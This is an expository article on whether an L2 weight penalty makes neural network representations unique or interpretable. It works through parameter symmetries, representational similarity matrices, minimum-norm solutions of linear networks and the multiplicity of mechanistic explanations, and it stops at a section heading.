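# Is an L2 weight penalty, or another constraint, enough to make neural networks interpretable?

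## Networks that compute the same function with different hidden representations

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Interpretability research tries to work out how the trained network arrives at those answers by examining its inside. This is difficult partly because many settings of the weights, often infinitely many, give exactly the same output for every input, but the activity between input and output can be quite different from one setting to the next.

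Training often includes an L2 penalty, which penalizes large weights. Weight settings that compute the same function can differ in size, so the penalty favours those with smaller weights, and in some simple networks it rules out nearly all the alternatives. It is still unclear how far that result extends to the networks people use, and whether a person could understand the representation that remains.

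### One hidden layer

The smallest useful example has an input, one layer of hidden neurons and an output. Each hidden neuron multiplies the input numbers by its incoming weights, adds up the results together with a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The output is a second weighted sum, this time over the hidden neurons, and its coefficients are the readout weights. With $N$ hidden neurons,

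$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j),$$

where $w_j$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $j$, $b_j$ is its bias, $a_j$ its readout weight (or weights, if there are several outputs) and $\sigma$ the activation function. Papers often call this a two-layer network, because they count the layers of weights. If $\sigma$ does nothing and there are no biases, the network is linear.

The hidden representation of an input is the pattern of activity it produces in the hidden layer. For example, a network can compute the absolute value $|x|$ with two ReLU neurons. One has incoming weight 1, the other has incoming weight −1, both have readout weight 1, and neither has a bias. The first neuron is active only for positive inputs, and the second only for negative ones. Input 2 has the hidden representation (2, 0), and input −1 has (0, 1).

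### The L2 penalty

In 1991 Krogh and Hertz, in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, wrote the penalised loss in the form still in use:

$$E(w)=E_0(w)+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

$E_0$ measures the error on the training examples, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily large weights count. Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of the loss. The slope of the added term is $\lambda w_i$, so a step of size $\eta$ becomes

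$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w_i-\eta\,\frac{\partial E_0}{\partial w_i}.$$

An L2 penalty shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, which is why it is also called weight decay. If a weight has no effect on the error, only the penalty changes it, so it decays exponentially toward zero.

Krogh and Hertz wanted to improve performance on new examples. In a single-layer linear network with fewer examples than weights, the solutions form a flat valley and all fit the training data equally well. Even an infinitesimal weight decay selects the point in the valley with the smallest norm. A decay of the right size also stops the network from fitting some of the noise in the training targets. For networks with hidden layers, they could argue only locally, because the valley is probably curved and there may be others elsewhere. A small decay then finds the point with the smallest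 norm in whichever valley training has reached. They also tested weight decay on NetTalk, a task of turning spelling into pronunciation, using a network of about 8,400 weights, and the error on unseen words clearly fell.

The reasons for using weight decay have since shifted. Apte (2026) argues in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* that overfitting is unlikely when training examples far outnumber weights, and that the main benefits now are steadier training and a lower final loss. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* that weight decay slows the growth of the loss surface's curvature when training small image classifiers. But overfitting is still a problem when data are scarce. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), ordinary language models with a billion weights were trained on the same billion tokens of text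 96 times, and removing weight decay made them much worse. None of these reasons concerns interpretability, so if weight decay makes a network easier to interpret, it does so as a side effect.

Weight decay in AdamW, a widely used optimiser, is also not equivalent to adding an L2 term to the loss. As Apte notes, AdamW rescales the gradient for each weight but applies the shrinkage separately. A theorem about the L2 penalty therefore does not automatically cover AdamW's weight decay.

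What the penalty does to equivalent solutions is easiest to see in a chain of one input, one linear hidden neuron and one output. The output is $w_2w_1x$. Suppose the task is to multiply the input by 6. The weights (6, 1) solve it, and so do (√6, √6). The squares sum to 37 in the first case and to 12 in the second. For a general pair $(a,\,6/a)$,

$$a^2+\frac{36}{a^2}=\left(a-\frac{6}{a}\right)^2+12,$$

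so no pair gets below 12, and only pairs with two equal weights reach it. There are two of those, (√6, √6) and (−√6, −√6). The penalty has cut an infinite curve of solutions down to two points, which differ only in the sign of the hidden activity. For the input 1, that activity is 6 in the first network and about 2.45 in the balanced one.

Training with an L2 penalty also makes the network's output slightly wrong. If $E_0$ is half the squared error on the input 1, the penalised loss is lowest where the product of the weights is $6-\lambda$ rather than 6. Theorists mostly avoid this by studying the minimum-weight-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that solve the task exactly.

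### Parameter symmetries

A parameter symmetry is a change to a network's weights that does not change the function it computes, such as increasing the first weight and decreasing the second to compensate. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known kinds, a few of which matter most for this subject.

The most obvious way to change a network's hidden representation without changing its function is to reorder its neurons. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their weights, leaves the output the same because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. With ReLU neurons, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive $\alpha$ and divide its readout weight by $\alpha$. The output stays the same because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Neurons with the S-shaped activation function tanh can't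 be rescaled this way, but one can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias, and readout weight without changing the output.

Other symmetries need spare neurons. One can duplicate a neuron and give the copies any readout weights that sum to the original (for example, 5 and −4 if the original was 1). One can also add a neuron with any incoming weights and a readout weight of zero, which Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) call a nuisance neuron in *Not all solutions are created equal*. It responds to inputs but has no influence on the output.

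Linear networks are looser still. Write the network as $y=W_2W_1x$, with the incoming weights in the matrix $W_1$ and the readout weights in $W_2$. Between the two one can insert any invertible matrix $Q$ and its inverse:

$$W_2W_1=(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1).$$

The hidden representation changes from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$, which may stretch, shear or rotate it, but the output stays the same. With 1,000 hidden neurons, $Q$ has a million adjustable entries, whereas rescaling a ReLU layer of that size involves only a thousand adjustable factors. Most choices of $Q$ would change the output of a ReLU network because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons receive 1 and −1, adding them and then applying ReLU gives 0, but applying ReLU to each and then adding gives 1.

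### The representational similarity matrix

Measuring how much a symmetry changes a representation requires a comparison that ignores trivial differences such as the order of the neurons. The usual tool in this literature is the representational similarity matrix (RSM), the table of inner products between the hidden representations of every pair of inputs. The inner product of two representations is the sum of their neuron-by-neuron products. If the columns of a matrix $H$ are the hidden representations, the RSM is $H^{\top}H$.

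In the network for $|x|$, the inputs −1, 1 and 2 have the hidden representations (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The RSM is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&2\\0&2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros mean that the hidden representation of −1 is orthogonal to those of the two positive inputs. The 2 is the inner product of (1, 0) and (2, 0), which point in the same direction.

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that an RSM is a sum over neurons. Each neuron contributes a table of the products of its responses to each pair of inputs, so the effect of each symmetry is easy to work out. Rescaling a neuron by $\alpha$ multiplies its contribution by $\alpha^2$, copying a neuron adds its contribution a second time, and a nuisance neuron adds a contribution of its own. Every network below computes $|x|$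 exactly.

| Network | RSM for inputs −1, 1, 2 (row by row) | Sum of squared weights and biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original, or with its neurons reordered | 1 0 0 / 0 1 2 / 0 2 4 | 4 |
| First neuron rescaled by 3 | 1 0 0 / 0 9 18 / 0 18 36 | 11.1 |
| Second neuron duplicated, readout weight halved | 2 0 0 / 0 1 2 / 0 2 4 | 4.5 |
| Nuisance neuron ReLU(x + 3) added | 5 8 10 / 8 17 22 / 10 22 29 | 14 |

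The original network has the smallest sum of squared weights, so an L2 penalty would favour it, but other networks also have a sum of 4. Replacing the second neuron with two copies, each with incoming weight −1/√2 and readout weight 1/√2, leaves both the sum and the RSM unchanged. The penalty can therefore determine the RSM but not how many neurons produce it.

The linear case works the same way. A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs can copy its input with both weight matrices equal to the identity. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have an inner product of 0, and the squared weights sum to 4. Insert

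$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its inverse, and the inner product becomes 1 while the sum rises to 6. A rotation, on the other hand, would leave both the RSM and the sum alone. Braun and colleagues proved that in two-layer linear networks the minimum-weight-norm solutions all share a single RSM.

### Spare neurons and the size of the freedom

*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) traces the search for symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged, to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Sussmann proved the central early result in 1992. If a tanh network has one hidden layer and no smaller network computes the same function, then the only equivalent settings of its weights come from exchanging hidden neurons and flipping their signs. Ten hidden neurons allow $10!\times 2^{10}$ such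 settings, about 3.7 billion, but they are all the same network for practical purposes. Neither operation changes the inner product between two inputs' hidden representations, so all the settings give the same RSM.

In these tanh networks, the function fixes the RSM unless the network is redundant, meaning that it has more neurons than the function needs. (A ReLU network can rescale its neurons without changing the function even at its smallest size.) Weights chosen at random almost never make a network redundant, but, as Farrugia-Roberts points out, training does not choose weights at random. Farrugia-Roberts also showed that, for a redundant tanh network, the weight settings that compute the same function form one connected set. Any two of them are joined by a path of straight segments along which the function stays the same. If the function needs no more than half the neurons, seven segments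 are enough.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) uses reordering and rescaling to tighten estimates of how complex a class of networks is.

### Why it matters for reading a network

In the original network for $|x|$, the hidden representations of −1 and 1 have an inner product of 0, so someone who examined it would conclude that it sorts inputs by sign. In the version with the nuisance neuron, the same two inputs have an inner product of 8 and a cosine similarity of 0.87, which would suggest that the network treats them as nearly alike. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare a network with a brain. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes a method in which a researcher tests a model by comparing its table of distances between stimuli with the table measured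 in a brain region. How well the tables match may depend on which of many equivalent weight settings the model has, rather than on what it computes.

In practice, a network's hidden representations can vary greatly while it computes the same function. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images, laid out together, formed a picture of two elephants. This changed the network's exact outputs but none of its predicted labels on the training set. They also scrambled the representational similarity matrix (RSM) using only exact symmetries, which leave the outputs unchanged.

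Representations can also vary when no one is trying to change them. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks had similar accuracy, but their representations differed substantially in the middle and later layers. Networks with similar accuracy can still compute quite different functions, so some of that variation may come from differences in what the networks compute.

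## What it would mean for a penalty to be enough

An L2 penalty can remove some of the variation between networks that do the same job. Whether it removes enough depends on whether the remaining differences matter to someone trying to interpret the network.

### Grades of uniqueness

Suppose a task depends on the size and brightness of a pictured object, and a network has a hidden layer of linear neurons. In one solution, the layer has two neurons, whose activities equal the size and the brightness. A large dark object then has the representation (1, 0), a small bright one (0, 1) and a large bright one (1, 1). The architecture, the training data and any penalty together rule out some of the other solutions. The table lists grades of uniqueness from weakest to strongest, with a code that each grade still allows.

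| What the conditions fix | A code still allowed for the three objects | What a reader can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Only the function | (1, 0, 5), (0, 1, 2), (1, 1, 9), with a readout weight of zero on the third neuron | The outputs |
| The representation, up to an invertible linear map | (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) | Which properties a weighted sum of the neurons can recover |
| The representation, up to a rotation or reflection | (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71), (0, 1.41) | The similarity of any two inputs' representations |
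| The representation, up to reordering and rescaling of neurons | (0, 3), (1, 0), (1, 3) | What each neuron responds to |
| The representation, matched to the true factors behind the data | (0, 3), (1, 0), (1, 3), provided that size and brightness are what really varied | Which real cause each neuron tracks |

Fixing only the function a network computes leaves its hidden layers almost free. Even the number of hidden layers can vary, as *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) shows with two ReLU networks that compute the same function, one with a single hidden layer and one with two. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Theiss and colleagues proved that the correlation between the network's RSM and any target RSM can be brought as close as one likes to 1, or to −1, without changing the function. This holds for almost any set of 1,001 inputs of 1,000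 numbers each. The proof guarantees it for networks with at least about 500,000 spare neurons, so the result is more extreme than anything likely to happen by accident.

An invertible linear map keeps all the information that a later weighted sum could use. In the table's example, size can still be recovered by subtracting the second activity from the first. But the inner product between the representations of the large dark object and the small bright one changes from 0 to 1. A rotation keeps the RSM but still mixes the neurons. In the rotated code, one neuron's activity is proportional to size plus brightness, and the other's is proportional to size minus brightness.

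Even in two-layer linear networks, the case theorists understand best, an L2 penalty determines the weights only up to a rotation of the hidden layer.

The next grade is not strictly stronger, because rescaling a neuron changes the RSM. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by allowing only reordering neurons and flipping their signs, which do not change the RSM.

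They also distinguish two meanings of "unique". A representation may come out the same in every training run, or it may match the factors that produced the data. The second is harder to achieve. If the true factors were size and brightness, and every run gave one neuron for their sum and another for their difference, the representation would be repeatable, but neither neuron would match a true factor. Data alone can't identify the true factors because, as *Position* (2026) notes, many different sets of hidden factors can produce the same observations. Theorems showing that the factors can be recovered need further assumptions about the data or the labels. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover only the concepts that people care about.

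Real networks meet these grades only approximately. Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same design and training data but separate training runs. For two copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the average mismatch was 22% of the diameter of the representation space when neurons could only be matched one to one. It fell to 15% when one representation could be rotated onto the other, and to 13% with any linear map. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, the figures were 38%, 21% and 18%. More freedom should always give a better fit, but most of the improvement came from rotation, which means the networks were more alike in their geometry than in what their individual neurons do.

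### Identifiable and interpretable

A representation is identifiable if the stated conditions determine it uniquely, except for a specified kind of change. It is interpretable if a person can correctly state what its parts stand for and how the network uses them. A representation can have either property without the other.

A code can be unique and still be unreadable. Suppose we require the first neuron to lie along the direction in which the hidden activity varies most, the second along the direction of next-most variation, and so on. If the amounts of variation all differ, this rule removes the remaining freedom to rotate the code and fixes every neuron up to its sign. But in a layer of 500 neurons, each could easily be a weighted mixture of hundreds of properties that, taken together, no word describes.

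A code can also be readable and have equally readable rivals. The task XOR takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Two ReLU neurons can do this in at least two ways:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

In the network on the left, one neuron's activity is the number of 1s in the input, and the other neuron is active only when both inputs are 1. In the network on the right, one neuron stands for "$a$ but not $b$" and the other for "$b$ but not $a$". Both networks are easy to read, but their RSMs differ. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have identical hidden representations in the left network and orthogonal ones in the right. When each neuron is scaled to minimise the sum of the squared weights and biases, that sum is about 9.8 on the left and 5.7 on the right. An L2 penalty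 therefore favours the network on the right, though it is no easier to understand. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and got two families of solutions with nearly uncorrelated RSMs.

Readability also depends on the reader. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give the example of explaining a medical prediction, where the notion "intraepithelial" may be essential for a doctor but gibberish to a patient. They argue that even a representation in which each part carries information about at most one true factor may not be interpretable, because its parts may not match a particular person's concepts. If they are right, even the strongest grade of uniqueness doesn't guarantee readability. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the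 reader's purpose matters too, because someone who wants to make a crude change to a model needs less detail than someone who wants to guarantee its performance.

There is still reason to expect uniqueness to help. In an attention head, a component of most language models, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product. Different pairs of matrices can have the same product, so a researcher who studies one matrix alone may find patterns that don't affect the output. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this kind of freedom hides the features a network computes with. They propose that a description unaffected by it is likely to be more interpretable. This is plausible but unproven, and an L2 penalty is only one way to get such a description.

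### One network, many explanations

Even if a penalty left only one possible setting of the weights, people could still explain that network in several ways. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They studied mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a network carries out and find where in the network each step happens.

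Researchers usually do this in one of two orders. Some first look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what its neurons compute. Others start with a candidate algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. To check a match, they change an intermediate result in the algorithm, make the corresponding change to the neurons, and see whether the outputs still agree.

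Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. When they started with candidate algorithms instead, they tested only two and found 159 perfect ways to place them in the network, with at least one for each.

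The totals somewhat overstate how much the explanations disagree. The network has only six hidden neurons and 18 connections, so many of the circuits must overlap heavily, and the same algorithm counts as a separate explanation when it appears in a different part of the network. But the two algorithms are different accounts of how the network computes XOR, and both passed the test perfectly.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers alone.

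Something similar happens in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is Simba and final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activity with values from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons, and in 17 of those 28 cases found two subsets that shared no neurons and each had this effect.

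Whether this matters depends on how much the explanations disagree. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using inputs made of common or rare tokens. The circuits had different connections but seemed to do the same computation. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance.

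Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much deeper disagreement after varying the analysis method. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, an older language model, works out which person a sentence refers to. The study ran thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and used a fixed rule to turn each resulting circuit into a statement that a company might file with a regulator. Two statements disagreed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. The circuits' functional behaviour was also nearly uncorrelated, so the statements were not just different descriptions of one mechanism. Mahale studied only one model and one task, but the result shows that fixed weights don't guarantee agreement between competent analysts.

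One response, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict or control the network. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. People who want a single explanation need some other basis for choosing one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends favouring explanations with properties that reliably indicate truth. Simplicity is a natural candidate, but it did not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues.

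The pragmatic view seems right for an engineer who wants to change one behaviour and can check the result. It works less well for an audit, where contradictory reports on the same system are of little use.

### The argument in four premises

Interpretability has no agreed definition to test a penalty against. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) avoid this problem by assuming that someone can judge each possible network interpretable or not. They allow two settings of the weights to be judged differently even if both compute the same function. In those terms, an L2 penalty is enough if every network it selects would be judged interpretable, even if it selects more than one.

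Most of the theory on L2 penalties concerns uniqueness, however, and an argument from uniqueness to interpretability needs four premises:

1. The penalty selects one representation, up to a stated kind of change.
2. The selected representation reflects the task.
3. Training reaches it.
4. A person can read it.

The first premise is mathematical. For a given class of networks, a proof can establish it and a counterexample can refute it.

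The second is partly mathematical. Where theorists have a formula for the selected RSM, they can compare it with the structure of the task, but in other networks researchers have to measure the RSM. Braun and colleagues call any representation "task-specific" if the training data fully determine its RSM. The term can mislead because that RSM may depend a good deal on the statistics of the inputs, as it does in their minimum-weight-norm solutions.

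The third premise is mainly empirical for the networks people use, though theorists can prove it in some simple cases. Braun and colleagues deliberately leave it aside and describe the solutions that exist, regardless of how a network might reach one. In the linear networks they study, every local minimum is a global one, but they note that this does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a minimum. Practical training also stops after a finite time and often uses AdamW, whose weight decay is not an L2 penalty.

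The fourth premise is empirical, so no theorem about weights can establish it. To test it, people must try to say what the parts of a representation stand for, and there must be a way to check their answers. The test also needs a comparison with networks trained without the L2 penalty, because people might be able to interpret those just as well.

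## Two-layer linear networks: where the penalty fixes the geometry

The claim that an L2 penalty selects one representation holds most clearly in two-layer linear networks. Braun and colleagues found every setting of the weights that fits a dataset as well as possible, then identified the settings with the smallest weights. Their results apply to any training data, as long as the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output.

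Consider a task with two items, A and B. Their inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a format researchers call one-hot because each input contains a single 1. The targets are (4, 0) and (0, 1), so the network has to compute the map

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

or diag(4, 1) for short. With two hidden neurons, one solution sets both weight matrices to diag(2, 1). Item A then has the hidden representation (2, 0) and item B has (0, 1). The squared weights sum to 10, and the RSM is diag(4, 1), so the two items are orthogonal.

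Here is another solution:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden representations are now (2, 0) and (1, 1), and the RSM is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The two items have a cosine similarity of 0.71 in the hidden layer, so someone who looked only there might conclude that the network treats them as related, although nothing in the task relates them. The −2 in the readout weights cancels the overlap before it reaches the output. The squared weights sum to 15, more than in the first solution, so an L2 penalty favours the first.

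### The set of exact solutions

A linear network has the lowest possible squared error when

$$W_2W_1\Sigma_{xx}=\Sigma_{yx},$$

where $\Sigma_{xx}$ is the average of $xx^{\top}$ over the training examples and $\Sigma_{yx}$ is the average of $yx^{\top}$. This is the usual condition for linear regression, with the product $W_2W_1$ as the matrix of coefficients. It constrains the two weight matrices only through their product, and only for the kinds of input that occur in training.

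Braun and colleagues divide the possible directions of input into three groups. Suppose the inputs are an object's size, brightness and temperature, the target is its size, and every training object has a temperature of zero. Size is relevant. Brightness is irrelevant, because it varies in training but the best linear map does not use it. Temperature is unobserved. In every exact solution, the incoming weights have the form

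$$W_1=Q\sqrt{S}\,V^{\top}+\Gamma_1P_i+\Gamma_2P_u .$$

The first term maps the relevant directions into the hidden layer. $S$ and $V$ come from the data, while $Q$ can be any matrix with linearly independent columns. $P_i$ and $P_u$ pick out the irrelevant and unobserved directions, and $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$ can map them into the hidden layer in nearly any way.

Irrelevant information can even share neurons with relevant information. Suppose one neuron responds to size plus brightness and another to brightness alone, with readout weights of 1 and −1. The output is still the size, but the squared weights sum to 5, compared with 2 for a single neuron that responds only to size. The only restriction on $\Gamma_1$ is that the readout must be able to subtract out the irrelevant information in this way, which requires at least as many irrelevant dimensions to reach the hidden layer outside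 the relevant part as inside it.

### Four regions

Within this set, Braun and colleagues distinguish four regions according to what, if anything, the weights minimise besides the training error. The smallest network that shows the difference has two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output. The hidden neuron has incoming weights $a$ and $b$ and readout weight $c$, and the only training example has input (1, 0) and target 4. The second input is always zero in training, so $b$ has no effect on the training error.

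| Region | What the weights also minimise | Solutions in the small network | Possible RSMs for the training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | $ac=4$, any $b$ | Almost any |
| Least-squares | Squared entries of the product $W_2W_1$ | $ac=4$, $b=0$ | Almost any |
| Minimum-representation-norm | Squared hidden activity on the training inputs, plus squared readout weights | $a=c=\pm2$, any $b$ | Exactly one |
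| Minimum-weight-norm | Squared weights in both layers | $a=c=\pm2$, $b=0$ | Exactly one |

Least-squares solutions differ from general ones only in how they respond to inputs that never occurred in training, so the two regions allow the same hidden representations of the training inputs. A minimum-representation-norm solution also leaves $b$ free, because $b$ produces no hidden activity during training. An L2 penalty penalizes $b$ directly and removes it.

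### The formula for the smallest weights

The formula for the minimum-weight-norm solutions uses the singular value decomposition, which breaks any matrix into independent channels:

$$M=USV^{\top}=\sum_i s_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}.$$

Each channel takes the input's component along one direction $v_i$, multiplies it by a strength $s_i$ (the singular value), and outputs the result along another direction $u_i$. The input directions are mutually orthogonal, and so are the output directions. For diag(4, 1), the strengths are 4 and 1, and the input and output directions are the coordinate axes.

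If $M$ is the least-squares map for the data, all the minimum-weight-norm solutions have the form

$$W_1=R\sqrt{S}\,V^{\top},\qquad W_2=U\sqrt{S}\,R^{\top},$$

where $R$ is any matrix whose columns are orthogonal and have length 1. Each layer supplies the square root of each channel's strength. The chain of two weights with product 6 behaved the same way: its smallest solution was (√6, √6).

The proof minimises the sum of squared weights subject to the condition for lowest error. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a balance condition,

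$$W_1W_1^{\top}=W_2^{\top}W_2 .$$

On the diagonal, this means each hidden neuron's incoming and readout weights have the same sum of squares. The off-diagonal entries must match too. Balanced layers have the same singular values and use the same directions in the hidden layer, and the required product then fixes those singular values at $\sqrt{s_i}$. The solution with a penalty of 15 is not balanced, because its first neuron has squared incoming weights that sum to 5 and squared readout weights that sum to 4, while the second neuron's sums are 1 and 5.

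### Why the RSM is unique

If the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, the RSM of a minimum-weight-norm solution is

$$X^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_1X=X^{\top}V\sqrt{S}\,R^{\top}R\,\sqrt{S}\,V^{\top}X=X^{\top}VSV^{\top}X .$$

$R$ drops out because $R^{\top}R$ is the identity, and the remaining terms come from the data. The RSM is unique even when two channels have the same strength, since $VSV^{\top}$ is still unique although $V$ is not. $R$ still affects the individual neurons, since it can rotate the hidden layer freely.

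In a general or least-squares solution, $Q$ replaces $R$, and $Q^{\top}Q$ can be almost anything. For the two-item task, the weights can produce any RSM in which neither item's representation is a multiple of the other's. To produce a chosen RSM $K$, we can factor it as $K=L^{\top}L$ and set $W_1=L$ and $W_2=ML^{-1}$, which keeps the product $W_2W_1$ equal to $M$.

Braun and colleagues call a representation "task-agnostic" if its RSM depends on which of the equivalent weights the network has. They gave an extreme example using a task of 16 items arranged in a tree of categories. A pea, for instance, is alive, a plant and a vegetable. Each item's input was a random vector, and its target was a list of 31 ones and zeros marking the categories it belonged to. They found an exact solution in which the hidden activity for the 16 items, laid out as a picture, formed an elephant, and none of the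 RSM's considerable structure came from the categories.

This freedom can mislead anyone who compares networks. In another simulation, Braun and colleagues moved small linear networks at random through the set of exact solutions and compared their RSMs. The correlation between RSMs fluctuated unpredictably among least-squares solutions, whether or not the two networks computed the same function, but stayed constant among minimum-weight-norm solutions. They also predicted one network's hidden activity from another's by linear regression, which neuroscientists often use to compare models with brains. The accuracy depended more on which regions of the solution set the two networks came from than on whether they computed the same function. Task-agnostic networks predicted others well because they also carry information irrelevant to the task, so a high score is weak evidence that two networks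 work alike.

### The nuclear norm

An L2 penalty on the two weight matrices also has a simple meaning for the function they compute. The smallest possible sum of squared weights for a map $M$ is twice the sum of its singular values:

$$\min_{W_2W_1=M}\left(\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2\right)=2\sum_i s_i=2\lVert M\rVert_* .$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$, and $\lVert M\rVert_*$ is the nuclear norm of $M$, the sum of its singular values.

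To prove it, start from the fact that $U^{\top}MV=S$. The sum of the singular values is therefore the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $U^{\top}W_2W_1V$, and

$$\sum_i s_i=\operatorname{tr}\!\left(U^{\top}W_2\,W_1V\right)\le\lVert U^{\top}W_2\rVert\,\lVert W_1V\rVert\le\lVert W_2\rVert\,\lVert W_1\rVert\le\tfrac12\left(\lVert W_1\rVert^2+\lVert W_2\rVert^2\right).$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because projecting a matrix onto orthogonal directions cannot make it larger, and the third because the product of two numbers is never more than half the sum of their squares. With the balanced weights, every inequality becomes an equality. For the two-item task, the singular values add up to 5, so no solution can have a penalty below 10. In the solution with a penalty of 15, the last three quantities in the chain are 7.35, 7.35 and 7.5, all well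 above the singular values' sum of 5.

In *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, Li and Huang (2026) count this equivalence among the exact algebraic consequences of an L2 penalty. The equivalence implies that any non-negligible penalty favours maps with few channels.

### What a penalty of finite strength does

Suppose the loss is half the squared error, summed over the two items, plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of squared weights. By the result above, minimising it over the weights is the same as minimising

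$$\tfrac12\lVert \hat M-M\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert \hat M\rVert_*$$

over the map $\hat M$ that the network computes. Cai, Candès and Shen (2008), in *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion*, proved that this problem has exactly one solution. It keeps the directions of $M$, subtracts $\lambda$ from every singular value, and replaces any that would become negative with zero.

With $\lambda=0.5$, the network computes diag(3.5, 0.5) instead of diag(4, 1). The RSM is also diag(3.5, 0.5), so the ratio between the two items' squared activity grows from 4 to 7. With $\lambda=1$, the network computes diag(3, 0). The code is simpler because the network no longer computes the output for item B. Item B produces no hidden activity, so someone examining the network could not tell that B was ever part of the task.

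How often a feature occurs also matters. Suppose the loss averages over training examples, and only a tenth of them show item B. Each item's strength then falls by $\lambda$ divided by the item's frequency, so a penalty of 0.1 deletes B but only reduces A from 4 to 3.89. An L2 penalty therefore tends to remove rare or weak features first, and those might be the ones an auditor cares about.

*A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) allows the two layers to have different penalty strengths, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. For its loss, which omits the factors of one half, the amount subtracted is $\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}$. Unequal strengths make one layer's weights larger relative to the other's, which multiplies the whole RSM by a constant but doesn't change its angles.

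In *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022) found that, for a two-layer linear network with one output, the best solution under the penalty has all its weights at zero exactly when the squared length of the average of input times target is at most $\lambda_1\lambda_2$. This holds even if the inputs are correlated.

### Two minimum-norm rules, two geometries

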